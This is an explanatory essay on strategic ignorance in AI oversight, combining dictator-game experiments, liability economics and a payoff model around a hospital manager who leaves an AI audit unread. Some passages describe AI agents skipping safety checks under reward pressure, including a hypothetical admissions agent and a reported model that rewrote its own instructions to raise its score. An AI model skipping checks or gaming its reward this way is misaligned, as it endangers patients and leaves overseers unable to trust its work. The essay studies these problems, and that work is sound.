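# Strategic Ignorance in AI Oversight: When Human Overseers and AI Agents Avoid Checking

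## What strategic ignorance is

Strategic ignorance is the choice not to find something out because knowing it would bring a duty, a loss or blame. Psychologists also call it willful ignorance. It matters for AI because people and companies are supposed to supervise AI systems, and supervision fails if they avoid checking.

Suppose a hospital manager is about to launch an AI system that ranks incoming patients by urgency. An outside auditor has tested the system and sent the manager a report. If the report shows a safety problem, hospital policy requires the manager to delay the launch until someone fixes it, but no policy requires the manager to read the report before launching. By leaving it unread, the manager can keep the launch on schedule and truthfully say "I didn't know" if a patient later comes to harm.

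That last advantage is deniability, the ability to say truthfully, or at least credibly, that one did not know. A check is any step that would reveal whether an action is harmful or forbidden, such as opening the report, reading a log or running a test. The manager is an overseer, a person or body responsible for reviewing what an AI system does and able to stop it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes oversight as monitoring, validating, intervening in or overriding what an automated system does.

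Some of the systems under review do more than print a ranking. AI agents are AI systems that take actions in several steps, such as searching, running code or sending messages, to finish a task. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) explain that a language model turns the user's goal into a plan, and a layer of software carries out the plan using tools, files and outside services. An agent version of the hospital system might look up a patient's record, reserve a bed and message the ward. It could also make or skip checks of its own, such as opening the allergy page before acting.

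The phrase "strategic ignorance" has a second use. The sociologist Linsey McGoey told New Humanist that economists and psychologists tend to mean a person avoiding inconvenient facts, while sociologists and historians usually mean something closer to exploiting unknowns to gain or keep power. The hospital manager fits the first meaning. A company that profits because nobody has studied its product is closer to the second, though both meanings apply once somebody at the company decides not to commission the study.

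### Other reasons a report goes unread

An unopened report proves very little on its own, because the manager may never have heard of it. In *Information Avoidance*, a review of research on why people turn information down, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) count avoidance as active only if the person knows the information exists.

Overseers can remain honestly ignorant of an error even after they check. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, scientists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, averaging across all the flies. The agent used one fly to represent the group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin, and anyone who reviewed only the answer would have approved it in good faith.

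A reviewer may also know about a log and want to read it, but not manage to. Passi and Singh cite a study in which a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages, leaving a 7,230-word record, to work out which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. Requests for approval pile up too. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that by the three-hundredth routine request, a reviewer is primed to keep clicking "Approve", so a system that asks for human approval more often can end up less safe. Mitchell and colleagues use the common name for this, approval fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they handle such requests. The researchers advise toolmakers not to treat a run of approvals as a stable preference, because it may just reflect tiredness.

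Automation bias, unlike strategic ignorance, is a tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny whether or not anyone gains by it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) recalls flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots overlooked problems that the automation had missed, or followed its faulty prompts. Error rates reached around 55 percent in scenarios where information that would have exposed the mistake was available. Pilots have nothing to gain from missing a fault. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that overseers stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. That awareness would do little to get the hospital manager to open the report, since the manager may be leaving it shut precisely out of distrust for the system.

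Skipping a check is sensible when it takes more effort than it is worth, as when the report takes three days to read and could reveal only a misspelt menu. AI models can also check less when checking carries a penalty. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, put four models in a position similar to the manager's. Each could look at safety evidence or deploy a system at once, with 100 points for a successful launch. When looking carried no penalty and created no duty, all four looked every time. Tafveez then deducted 60 points for looking and changed nothing else. The inspection rate, which is the share of cases in which a person or model makes an optional check before acting, fell to between 18 and 72 percent, depending on the model.

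### The free-check test

A strategic avoider would decline the check even if it were free. This is Golman and colleagues' second condition for active avoidance, and it distinguishes strategic ignorance from most behaviors that resemble it.

"Free" has to cover time and attention as well as money. Golman and colleagues exclude people who ignore information to save mental effort, because the information isn't free to them. If an assistant summarized the audit in one line and offered to read it aloud, the manager who was swamped would accept, as would the one who thought the full report was too long and the one who had never heard of the audit. The strategic avoider would still refuse to hear it.

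Some people will even pay not to know. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff, who offered participants tests for two types of herpes virus. Five percent gave up $10 to avoid learning their result for the first type, and 16 percent did so for the second, which most participants considered more serious. The price of the test cannot explain these refusals, because participants lost money by refusing.

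They may, however, have come from dread of bad news, which is different from wanting to escape a duty. The pilots could have used the information with almost no effort and didn't, but it would be odd to say that they declined it. Both problems call for a further step, which is to keep the check easy and change the consequences of knowing. If the hospital dropped its rule about delaying launches and the manager then opened the report, the rule was probably why the manager hadn't opened it before. The change should have little effect on automation bias or on dread of the news itself.

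Outside a laboratory, few checks are free, and people may have more than one motive for skipping them. Golman and colleagues point out that people can use the cost of a test to justify, to others or to themselves, a refusal that had other causes. A manager who says "I was swamped that week" may be giving the real reason for not checking, or may have welcomed the excuse. Inattention is equally hard to distinguish from avoidance. In *Reluctant altruism* (2025), Vu and Molho discuss experiments where people can skip learning how their choice affects a stranger's pay. They report that substantially fewer participants stayed ignorant when they had to ask not to be told, which suggests that many had just done what took the least effort. But they conclude that inattention cannot be the only cause, since people who sought the information then gave more than people who received it automatically.

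### Why duties wait for knowledge

The manager's choice matters more because it usually affects what the manager is answerable for. Duties to stop a launch, report a fault or repair it tend to begin when someone knows about the fault. This makes sense, because nobody can report a fault they haven't noticed, and it seems unfair to punish them for failing to. Blame also depends on knowledge, since launching a system known to be dangerous looks far worse than launching one that turns out to be dangerous. Limiting duties and blame in this way protects people who honestly don't know about a fault, but it also lets others avoid responsibility by choosing not to find out.

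The hospital's policy has this gap because it requires a delay if the report describes a problem but doesn't require the manager to read it. Lengthening the compulsory delay for known problems could even backfire, because the manager would have more to lose by reading the report.

People can also use deniability to reassure themselves. The philosophy paper *You oughta know on the possibility of morally mandatory knowledge* argues that some people avoid knowledge that would be enough to move them to act, partly to keep plausible deniability and partly to keep seeing themselves as moral. If so, the manager might leave the report closed even if no inspector would ever ask about it.

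It is less clear how much such ignorance should excuse. *A Framework for Blaming Willful Ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) reviews how people assign blame in these cases and asks whether willful ignorance deserves the same treatment as ordinary ignorance. In some cases, criminal courts apply the doctrine of willful blindness, which treats a person who deliberately avoided learning a fact as if they had known it. Any rule like that is hard to apply to the unopened report, because someone has to determine whether the manager was avoiding it or was just busy.

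### Reviewers, companies and agents

The most familiar candidate for strategic ignorance is the individual reviewer who approves an agent's actions or reads its logs and has to act if a problem turns up. The reviewer often risks something small and personal by looking, such as a late evening or an unpopular delay. Passi and Singh warn that reviewers risk becoming "moral crumple zones" who take the blame for failures that others shaped, so a reviewer might well value deniability. But a signed approval ties the reviewer to the decision, so looking away may not protect them.

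A company can avoid knowledge in ways that no single employee can, because it chooses which studies to commission, which logs to keep, and who sees the results. Every employee may be acting in good faith while the company stays ignorant of something it could easily have learned. A reviewer with three hundred requests to clear is overloaded, but whoever set the staffing may have chosen not to hire a second reviewer in order to avoid learning more. A small budget would also explain the understaffing.

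It isn't clear that an AI agent can want deniability, but how developers train it could still lead it to skip checks in a way that looks strategic.

The behaviour of a modern AI model depends on a very large number of adjustable connection strengths, called weights. Developers first set these by training the model on enormous amounts of text and other data. Later they usually add reinforcement learning, or training by reward, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as giving a model positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for undesirable ones. The feedback may reflect human preferences or come from tasks with verifiable answers, as in mathematics and programming. Roughly, the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the kinds of behaviour found in high-scoring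 attempts more likely. The reward is just a number, and training doesn't require the model to enjoy it or be told what it is for.

Suppose developers score the hospital agent on how many admissions it completes. In some attempts it opens the allergy page first, and one time in ten it finds a conflict, has to call a doctor, and scores nothing for that patient. It always finishes when it skips the page. If the score doesn't count harm to patients, skipping the page scores higher on average, and training will tend to make skipping more common. This would happen even if opening the page took no time or effort, because the agent loses points when it finds a conflict.

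This example is invented, and it would take experiments to show whether real agents drift this way. Agents can also stop checking for more ordinary reasons. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), a model revised its own instructions to raise a score. Its checking rate fell from 51.1 to 0.3 percent because it had learned to predict what the check would reveal, and its team's success rose.

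But if training did shape the hospital agent like that, it would meet the free-check criterion just as the manager does. It would pass up a free check because of what follows from knowing, without fearing blame, protecting a good opinion of itself, or having any motive in the human sense. For an agent, "strategic" means that its checking changes when the consequences of knowing change. An experimenter can measure that without settling what the agent wants, or whether it wants anything.

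## Working out when not knowing pays

An overseer can have good reason to make one check and avoid another, so it helps to consider each check separately. The questions that matter are what the check could reveal, what the person who found that out would then have to do, how the penalty for doing harm knowingly compares with the penalty for doing it unknowingly, and who would learn that the person had skipped the check.

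The hospital audit could reveal a safety problem that would force the manager to delay the launch. Launching despite a known problem could end the manager's career, while launching without knowing about it might bring a reprimand. Nobody at the hospital tracks who reads audits.

People can misjudge that last answer. At their trial, top Enron executives argued that they should be cleared because they knew of no fraud. But *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas* (Grossman and van der Weele, 2013) reports that they had explicitly told the company's lawyers not to look into its accounting, an instruction that is itself evidence of deliberate ignorance.

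### Putting numbers on it

The answers can be turned into a small calculation. The figures below are invented and the units are arbitrary.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| B | What going ahead is worth to the person deciding | 100 |
| p | Chance that going ahead is harmful | 0.2 |
| d | Chance that someone traces the harm to that person | 0.5 |
| K | Sanction if the person knew | 1,000 |
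| N | Sanction if the person did not know | 100 |
| c | Cost of making the check | 5 |

A manager who skips the check always launches, and pays N only if the system is harmful and someone traces the harm. On average, skipping yields:

B − pdN

A manager who checks pays c and, assuming for now that the audit is always right, learns the truth. If the system is safe, the manager launches it. If it is harmful, the manager can stop and get nothing, or launch anyway and get B minus an expected sanction of dK. Stopping is the better choice if dK is at least B. A manager who would stop therefore launches only the safe systems, and checking yields:

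(1 − p)B − c

Checking pays if this second amount is larger than the first, which simplifies to:

p(dN − B) > c

The left side is the chance of finding a problem multiplied by what the manager gains from finding it. That gain is the sanction avoided, dN, minus the value of the launch given up, B.

Once K is large enough to make a manager who finds a problem stop, which in the example takes a K of 200, raising it further doesn't affect whether a manager looks. A manager who looks will stop if there is a problem and so avoids K, while one who doesn't look faces only N. The hospital could raise K from 1,000 to 10,000 and the manager still wouldn't open the audit.

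Some people would go ahead even after finding a problem, because for them dK is less than B. If they check, their payoff is B − pdK − c, which beats skipping the check only if pd(N − K) > c. This is impossible when N is no larger than K. Checking would then subtract c from their payoff and turn any unknowing harm into a knowing one.

With the figures in the table, skipping the check yields 100 − (0.2 × 0.5 × 100) = 90, and checking yields (0.8 × 100) − 5 = 75. If checking took no effort, it would still yield only 80. So effort explains 5 points of the 15-point gap, and the other 10 come from the consequences of knowing. This manager would therefore give up as many as 10 points to avoid being told the result.

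*Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) points out that in standard economic models, a person deciding alone is never worse off for having more information. That doesn't hold here because the sanction depends on what the manager knew. If N equalled K, it would hold, since a free check could then only help.

As long as dN is smaller than B, the manager has more reason to leave the audit unopened when the system is more likely to be dangerous. If the chance of a problem doubles to 0.4, skipping yields 80 and checking yields 55, so the gap grows from 15 points to 25.

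### Four ways to change the answer

The most direct remedy is to raise N, the sanction for unknowing harm. With the other figures fixed, checking is the better choice once 0.2 × (0.5N − 100) is more than 5, so N must exceed 250. This threshold depends heavily on d, the chance of tracing the harm. If d fell from 0.5 to 0.25, N would have to exceed 500.

Alternatively, courts could treat some unchecked harms as knowing ones, as they do under the doctrine of willful blindness. If they did so in a share q of the cases they traced, the average sanction for someone who hadn't looked would be qK + (1 − q)N, or 100 + 900q in the example. This exceeds 250 when q is above one in six. K now matters again, because ignorance no longer reliably protects against it. With K at 10,000, treating slightly more than one case in 66 as knowing would be enough.

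The hospital could also penalize the skipping itself. Suppose an inspector looks at a random 10 percent of the occasions when a manager should have checked, and imposes a sanction S on anyone who didn't. Skipping then yields 90 − 0.1S, which is worse than checking if S is above 150. This works even if nobody has been hurt or nobody can trace the harm, but the inspector has to be able to tell whether the manager really checked. A record that someone opened a file doesn't prove that they read it.

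In this example, making the check free lowers the threshold for each remedy but is not enough on its own. N would then have to exceed only 200, courts would have to treat only just over one in nine unchecked harms as knowing, and the penalty for skipping would have to exceed only 100.

The hospital could also change what happens after the manager finds a problem. So far, the manager has then lost the whole value of the launch, 100 points. If the hospital could fix the system quickly and cut that loss to 20 points, checking would yield 100 − (0.2 × 20) − 5 = 91 and would narrowly beat skipping, with the sanctions unchanged. But if whoever found a problem had to write it up and manage the repair, bringing the total loss to 150, N would have to exceed 350 for checking to beat skipping.

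### When the penalty is a worse opinion of oneself

People avoid knowledge even when nobody could punish them, which a calculation limited to outside sanctions can't explain. Grossman and van der Weele's model, published in revised form as *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (2017), adds a concern for self-image. A person first decides whether to find out if a good deed would help anyone, and then whether to do it. With the symbols changed slightly to fit those above, the person's payoff is:

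a(θW − g) − c + μR

Here a is 1 if the person does the good deed and 0 if not. The person gives up g to do the deed, which brings others a benefit W that may be zero. θ (theta) is how much the person cares about others, and only people who look give up c. R is the estimate of θ that an observer would form from what the person knew and did, and μ (mu) is how much the person cares about that estimate. The observer is the same person later, who remembers the deed but can't recall the real motive.

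Grossman and van der Weele explain how ignorance can protect people's self-image even when they know they chose it, by working out what the observer would conclude in each case. They assume that a few people are completely selfish and that the rest care about others to varying degrees. If a good deed is likely enough to help, and looking is neither too costly nor too well rewarded, there can be a stable pattern in which people above some threshold of θ look, and do the good deed if it would help, while those below it, apart from the completely selfish, stay ignorant and do nothing.

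In this pattern, someone who knowingly refuses to help looks completely selfish, while someone who refuses without looking could be anyone below the threshold, including people who care quite a bit. Choosing not to look therefore damages self-image, but less than knowingly refusing does. People just below the threshold can truthfully tell themselves that they would have helped if they had known. They avoid looking because they expect that knowing would make them feel obliged to give up more than they want to.

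The manager's calculation can be the same without outside sanctions. Suppose that knowingly endangering patients would lower the manager's self-respect by 120 points, and leaving the audit unopened would lower it by 10. A manager who found a problem would stop the launch, because the launch is worth less than 120. Skipping still yields 90 and checking still yields 75, so removing every formal penalty would not get this manager to open the audit.

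The same model allows a second stable pattern, in which people think worse of chosen ignorance than of knowing selfishness. In that pattern, if looking takes little effort, nobody who cares about self-image chooses ignorance. Grossman and van der Weele treat which pattern occurs as an empirical question. If the model is right, what people think of an unread audit could matter as much as the formal rules. In the example, the manager would read the audit if leaving it unread lowered the manager's self-respect by more than 25 points.

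Bénabou and Henkel suggest some reasons why ignorance is often a lighter offence than explicitly refusing to share. People can tell themselves that they weren't really paying attention, and they may remember their ignorance less clearly than a refusal. But in one set of experiments that Bénabou and Henkel review, self-image accounted for only about 19 to 34 percent of the decisions to avoid information.

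### Ignorance as self-control

Strategic ignorance can be a form of self-discipline rather than an excuse for bad behaviour. In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) model someone whose preferences change over time, so they may give in to temptation later despite planning not to. This person enjoys something that may harm their future welfare, and they can learn for free how harmful it is. In some cases they stop learning before they find out.

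Someone who avoids cigarettes because they believe the risk is very high might start smoking if they learned that it was somewhat lower, and smoke more than they now think wise. Keeping the higher estimate helps them stick to their plan. Carrillo and Mariotti find that every outcome with this kind of ignorance is better than full learning for all of the person's successive selves.

An overseer could have the same motive. A reviewer might prefer not to know that the last 500 outputs were all fine, because knowing would make it harder to read the next one carefully. A rule that punished all avoidance of information would penalize the hospital manager and also this reviewer, who avoids a fact in order to keep checking.

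Ignorance can also weaken self-control. *Strategic self-ignorance* models people who avoid information about future harm so that they can indulge without guilt. In its experiment with restaurant-style meals, 58 percent of participants ignored free calorie information, and those at risk ate significantly more as a result. Whether avoidance helps or hurts therefore depends on what the person would have done with the information.

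### What liability does to learning

The manager's calculation leaves out the harm to patients. Suppose patients lose H from a harmful launch. When everyone's gains and losses are counted, the check is worth making if p(H − B) > c, whereas for the manager it is worth making if p(dN − B) > c. The two conditions match when dN equals H, meaning that anyone who causes harm can expect to pay for all of it, whether or not they knew. If H is 1,000, the manager in the example expects to pay only 50 for a harmful launch.

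This is a simple version of a result in Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), where injurers also decide how careful to be. Someone who doesn't know how dangerous an activity is will choose a middling level of care, which is too much if the activity is safe and too little if it is dangerous. Learning the risk lets them adjust their care.

Shavell compared strict liability, where an injurer pays for harm regardless of knowledge or fault, with negligence, where an injurer pays only after failing to take due care. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, summarize the findings. Strict liability leads people to learn as much about risk as is best for society and to take the right amount of care. Negligence may or may not, depending on details such as whether liability is based on the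 decision to get informed or only on the care taken. Kaplow and Shavell argued in another 1992 article that negligence can even lead people to learn too much, because meeting the standard of care frees them from all liability.

Shavell's analysis assumed that injurers have no insurance and don't mind risk. Bajtelsmit and Thistle drop both assumptions and find that, under either rule, injurers can be better off not knowing, even when information is free. A company that doesn't know whether its product is dangerous can buy insurance at an average price. Finding out would either lower or raise that price, and a cautious company may prefer not to take that risk.

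Insurance can also undo the first remedy. Suppose the hospital raises N to 300. Skipping the audit now yields 70, so the manager reads it. If an insurer then covers half of N, for a premium that doesn't depend on whether the manager looked, skipping again beats reading by 10 points. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research that found only thirteen cases in 25 years in which outside company directors paid from their own pockets. But they note that insurers usually reprice liability policies every year, so a bad record still costs the policyholder money.

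### Where the assumptions fail

Sanctions can't take more than a person or company has. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, discusses this as the judgment-proof problem. A contractor with assets of 220 can't lose the 250 that would make checking worthwhile, whatever penalty the law sets. The same article covers firms that can't control their employees, which is a reason to calculate separately for each person. A large fine on the hospital barely changes N for a manager who will have changed jobs by the time it is imposed.

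Checks also miss things. If the audit catches only 80 percent of problems, N has to exceed 262.5 for checking to pay, only slightly more than the earlier 250. That holds only if the hospital treats a manager who read the audit and found nothing as not having known. If it assumed that anyone who opened the audit must have known, the manager would face K for every problem the audit missed, and checking would yield only 59. A record of who opened what can therefore discourage people from looking, even though an inspector would need that record to catch people who skip checks.

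Nobody knows p or d precisely, and few people do this calculation before deciding whether to open a file, but it is still useful for judging which changes are likely to help. Experiments support some of it. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, report that people avoid information less when it is cheaper to get. Their review gives less support to the prediction about suspicion, since it suggests that people more readily stay ignorant when a selfish choice is unlikely to hurt anyone. People also respond to factors the calculation leaves out. In one experiment Grossman and Hua describe, far fewer participants stayed ignorant when the choice to look and the choice of how to act appeared on separate screens.

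## Experiments on people who choose not to know

Much of what researchers know about strategic ignorance in people comes from one simple game and its many variations. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked whether people who share money in experiments care what others receive or mainly dislike appearing unfair. They compared a version of the game in which the effects of each choice were obvious with versions that left some moral wiggle room. Moral wiggle room is uncertainty about the effects of a choice that lets people act selfishly without seeming selfish to others or to themselves.

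### One free click

The researchers used a version of the dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has to accept the result. Participants played only once and never learned whom they had played with. In the basic version, the player dividing the money could choose option A, which paid them $6 and the other player $1, or option B, which paid each player $5. Choosing A over B therefore gave the chooser $1 more and the other player $4 less.

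In the hidden-information version, choosers could see their own payoffs, but question marks covered the other player's. They knew that one of two sets of payoffs applied, with equal probability:

| | If interests conflict | If interests align |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 for the chooser, $1 for the other player | $6 for the chooser, $5 for the other player |
| Option B | $5 for the chooser, $5 for the other player | $5 for the chooser, $1 for the other player |

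Choosers could click a button for free to see which column was the real one, or they could pick A or B without clicking.

Someone who picks B in the basic version because they want the other player to have $5 should click, then pick B if interests conflict and A if they align. Many people didn't. As Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, recounts, 44 percent never clicked. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, reprint the results for choosers whose interests really did conflict with the other player's:

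| What the chooser saw | Share choosing A |
|---|---|
| Other player's payoff visible from the start | 26% |
| Payoff hidden at first, all choosers | 63% |
| Payoff hidden at first, chooser clicked | 25% |
| Payoff hidden at first, chooser did not click | 100% |

People who clicked made almost the same choices as people who had seen everything from the start. The whole increase in selfish choices came from those who didn't click.

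Spiekermann points out that preferences about who gets how much can't explain this result on their own, since someone with such preferences would always click. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people had shared in the basic version mainly because they disliked appearing unfair.

Spiekermann and a colleague proposed a more charitable explanation. Some participants may believe that fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it would help. They would not be evading a duty to find out, because they don't think they have one. An employer could correct that belief by stating plainly that people have to check before they act. The hospital in the earlier example never told its manager this, and a manager could honestly assume that not checking was allowed.

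Larson and Capra worried that people might avoid looking because it required a click. Clicking takes a little effort and delays the payment, and people tend to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful failures to act. The researchers therefore replaced the computer with paper folders. Choosers had to open either a folder marked to reveal the other player's payoffs or one marked not to, so both options took the same effort, and the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen which. Still, 53 percent chose not to look. In games where the players' interests conflicted, selfish choices rose from 22 percent when all payoffs were visible to 78 percent when choosers could avoid seeing them. Only 27 of the 54 students made decisions, so the percentages are rough, but reluctance to make an extra click can't explain the result.

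### How common it is

Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, conducted a meta-analysis of experiments of this kind, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants and 56 treatment effects (measured differences between experimental conditions). On average, 40 percent of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid this information than when they received it automatically.

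Many of the people who avoided the information would apparently have made the selfish choice anyway, which limits how much a remedy can achieve. If the averages carried over to a workplace, making everybody look would change what about 16 people in 100 did, although about 40 would otherwise have avoided the information.

The average ignorance rates in these experiments may not apply to other settings, because the rates vary widely between studies. Grossman and Hua found rates between 16 and 73 percent, with a median of 44 percent, in 14 published studies that used the original game. An organization that wants to know how often its own staff avoid checks would have to measure it.

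People may also value the excuse of not knowing most when they feel most obliged to be generous. For *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, Robbett, Walsh and Matthews (2024) recruited 1,698 American Democrats and Republicans just before the 2022 midterm elections. With all payoffs visible, 40 percent chose selfishly when the other player supported the opposing party, but fewer than 20 percent did when the other player supported their own. When participants could avoid knowing the payoffs, about two-thirds did, whichever party the other player supported. Selfish choices then rose by 21 percentage points toward opponents and by 32 toward fellow partisans.

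If the same pattern holds at work, hiring reviewers who care about patients would not be enough to stop them from avoiding information. A reviewer who would feel terrible about knowingly endangering someone has more reason to leave a report unread than one who wouldn't mind.

### Excuses, hard choices and inattention

Someone who chooses selfishly without looking didn't necessarily want an excuse. In the original game, a chooser who doesn't click can expect the other player to get $3 on average from either option, but option A pays the chooser a dollar more. So even someone who doesn't click out of boredom has good reason to pick A.

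The meta-analysis tries to address this with the finding, which Vu and Molho rely on, that people who sought the information gave more than people who received it automatically. If ignorance were random carelessness, those who looked would be a typical sample of participants and would give about as much as those who were informed automatically. Since they gave more, the people who stayed ignorant were probably less willing to give.

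That is good evidence against carelessness as the only cause, but it doesn't show that people wanted an excuse. Both of the meta-analysis's results could appear even if nobody wanted one, if some openly selfish participants didn't click because no answer would change their minds and some generous participants overlooked the button. Giving would fall because of the oversights, and those who clicked would be more generous than average because the selfish participants hadn't clicked. The original experiment didn't find greater generosity among those who clicked, since 75 percent of the people who looked and found a conflict shared, compared with 74 percent when everything was visible.

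tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, consider it premature to conclude that selfishness is the main cause. They followed 878 online participants through four rounds of decisions over ten days, which let them compare the same person's choices in different situations.

In one situation, participants divided money between themselves and a charity. In another, they divided it between two charities, where one option was fairer and the other gave more in total. In a third, they chose between two charities where one option was simply better. Participants faced each situation once with everything visible and once with some of the charity payments hidden, which they could reveal for free with a click.

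An excuse for selfishness is useful only when the participant's own money is at stake. Even when it isn't, choosing between fairness and a larger total can be uncomfortable, and some people may avoid looking so they don't have to weigh the two. When one option is simply better, neither motive applies, so inattention is the most likely reason for not clicking.

| Decision | Stayed ignorant | Shift in choices when ignorance was possible |
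|---|---|---|
| Own money against a charity's | 22.5% | 12.1 points |
| Two charities, fairness against a larger total | 20.4% | 12.5 points |
| Two charities, one option simply better | 13.5% | 5.7 points |

The small difference between the first two rows could easily be chance. Subtracting one from the other suggests that excuses for selfishness explain only about 9 percent of the ignorance in the first situation. This estimate is probably too low, because the second figure includes relatively generous people who ignored information only when choosing between fairness and a larger total.

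Tracking individuals across situations gives a higher estimate of how often people use ignorance as an excuse. Of the decisions to stay ignorant when the participant's own money was at stake, 41 percent came from people who ignored information only in that situation, 19 percent from people who also ignored it when weighing fairness against the total, and 33 percent from people who ignored it every time. The 41 percent is probably too high an estimate of excuses, because many of those people took the money even when they could see what it cost the charity. Only 21 percent of the decisions came from people who ignored information solely when their own money was at stake, shared when everything was visible, and took the money when they could avoid knowing.

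tho Pesch and colleagues also found that people who switched from sharing to taking the money scored between the consistently generous and the consistently selfish on a standard measure of concern for others, as Grossman and van der Weele's self-image model predicts.

The study's percentages are approximate because they depend on inferring motives from patterns of choices. They may also understate inattention, for two reasons. Participants ignored information less in later rounds, and the hidden version of the easiest decision always came in the last round. The people who dropped out were also less conscientious and less generous than those who stayed.

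Each motive calls for a different remedy. Shorter reports and clearer warnings should help people who aren't paying attention, but they do little about people who would rather not know. For people who dread weighing one good against another, an organization could settle the trade-off in advance. If the hospital had already decided what error rate would stop a launch, the manager could read the audit without having to weigh a delay for many patients against a danger to a few. For excuse-seekers, the organization has to change the consequences of knowing and not knowing.

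### When people look and take the money anyway

In *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game*, Balafoutas, Sandakov and Zhuravleva (2021) expected to find strategic ignorance among officials who take bribes. They had 480 students at a Russian university play in groups of four. Two acted as firms competing for a government contract. They did an arithmetic task and could offer bribes to a third player, the official, who awarded the contract. The fourth was a citizen, whose income depended on how well the winning firm did on the task. The official faced a conflict whenever the firm that did worse offered the bigger bribe.

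In half of the sessions, officials saw the bribes but had to click to see how well each firm had performed. They chose not to click in only 25 of 300 decisions (8.3 percent). The option to stay ignorant made no clear difference to corruption. When the bigger bribe conflicted with the citizen's interests, officials chose it about half the time, whether or not they had that option.

One explanation is that officials didn't need an excuse. The players acting as firms and citizens expected 85 percent of officials to put the bribe first, although only 54 percent did. When nearly everyone in a group expects people to take bribes, taking one may do little harm to a person's self-image. Balafoutas and colleagues also suggest that corruption is such a sensitive subject that participants wanted all the facts before deciding. Only 60 officials could choose to avoid information, so the experiment could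 have missed a modest effect.

This result gives an overseer's employer reason not to treat a high inspection rate as a sign of safety. If everyone at the hospital expected managers to launch flawed systems, a manager might read the whole audit and launch anyway. A rule requiring managers to read it would then achieve nothing. The hospital would need to raise the penalty for knowingly causing harm, or give someone else the power to stop the launch.

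Balafoutas and colleagues also suggest that real officials who plead ignorance of corruption are often lying. The game is weak evidence for this because it had no police or courts, so the officials in it gained no legal protection by not knowing.

Other experiments have also found little effect. In *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors* (She and Sanfey, 2023), 114 online participants divided coins between themselves and charities. Hiding the charity's share behind a button didn't change how much people donated, though they looked more often when the money would go to the kind of charity they liked best. Grossman and Hua list further null results from Norway, donation experiments and settings that depend on trust, and no single explanation covers them all.

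### Changing the default or the price

Several experiments changed how people get the information rather than the information itself. Fewer people stay ignorant when they have to ask not to be told. In work by Grossman that Grossman and Hua review, simply requiring people to choose whether to be told also cut ignorance sharply.

Avoiding effort may be only part of why people stay with a default that keeps them ignorant. Grossman and Hua report that people readily overcame this default when ignorance no longer gave them an excuse for a selfish choice. The default may therefore work partly by making the excuse more believable. Someone who didn't press a button can say that they never thought about it, which is harder to say after ticking a box marked "do not show me". Yet half of the students in Larson and Capra's experiment opened the folder that kept them ignorant, so making people choose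 doesn't always get them to look.

The simplest remedy is to remove the choice. The hospital could print the audit's main finding on the form that the manager signs to approve the launch. Where that isn't practical, it could require the manager to record any decision not to read the audit. It could also loosen deadlines, because time pressure increases ignorance. The effect of layout is less predictable. Separate screens greatly reduced ignorance in one experiment but made almost no difference in another that Grossman and Hua describe, so a designer would have to test them.

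An organization can also set a default for the action itself. Vu and Molho describe an experiment in which software chose for people who didn't decide before a time limit. A quarter of participants let the software choose, and people who usually cared about others were the most likely to do this. A selfish default seemed to ease their guilt about giving less. If the hospital's system launched automatically unless somebody objected, it could ease well-meaning staff's guilt in the same way. Making "do not launch" the default would prevent this.

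Making information cheaper also helps, but in some experiments, some participants stayed ignorant even when doing so cost them money. Balafoutas and colleagues cite work by van der Weele in which 6 to 31 percent of participants stayed ignorant, depending on the costs and benefits they faced. How much the other person stood to gain had little effect.

They also cite a theoretical model by Serra-Garcia and Szech, which treats chosen ignorance as a compromise between money and self-image. In this model, a small payment for looking should persuade people who place little value on the excuse ignorance gives them, but not those who expect to lose a lot by knowing. An experiment that Vu and Molho review suggests that some people will pay to avoid an awkward choice. Participants could either divide $10 with someone else or leave with $9, and if they left, the other person would never learn of the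 game. Forty percent left, but almost nobody did when the other person wouldn't have known about the game anyway.

Payments that work in a laboratory could easily be too small elsewhere. In the original game, ignorance protected a gain of one dollar, so a 50-cent reward for clicking would have been half of what was at stake. The same reward would be negligible to a manager who stood to earn a promotion from a launch.

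### How other people respond to ignorance

The calculation for the hospital manager assumed that unknowing harm brings a smaller sanction than knowing harm. In 2014, Bartling, Engl and Weber tested whether people treat others more leniently if they chose not to know. Ignorance can protect people from punishment or blame, as tho Pesch and colleagues and Grossman and Hua both report. How much it protects them may depend on how observers assign responsibility.

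If colleagues or managers decide sanctions case by case, they may well be more lenient toward someone who avoided checking than toward someone who knew about the problem, even if no policy calls for it. A written penalty for skipping a required check would leave them less room for such leniency.

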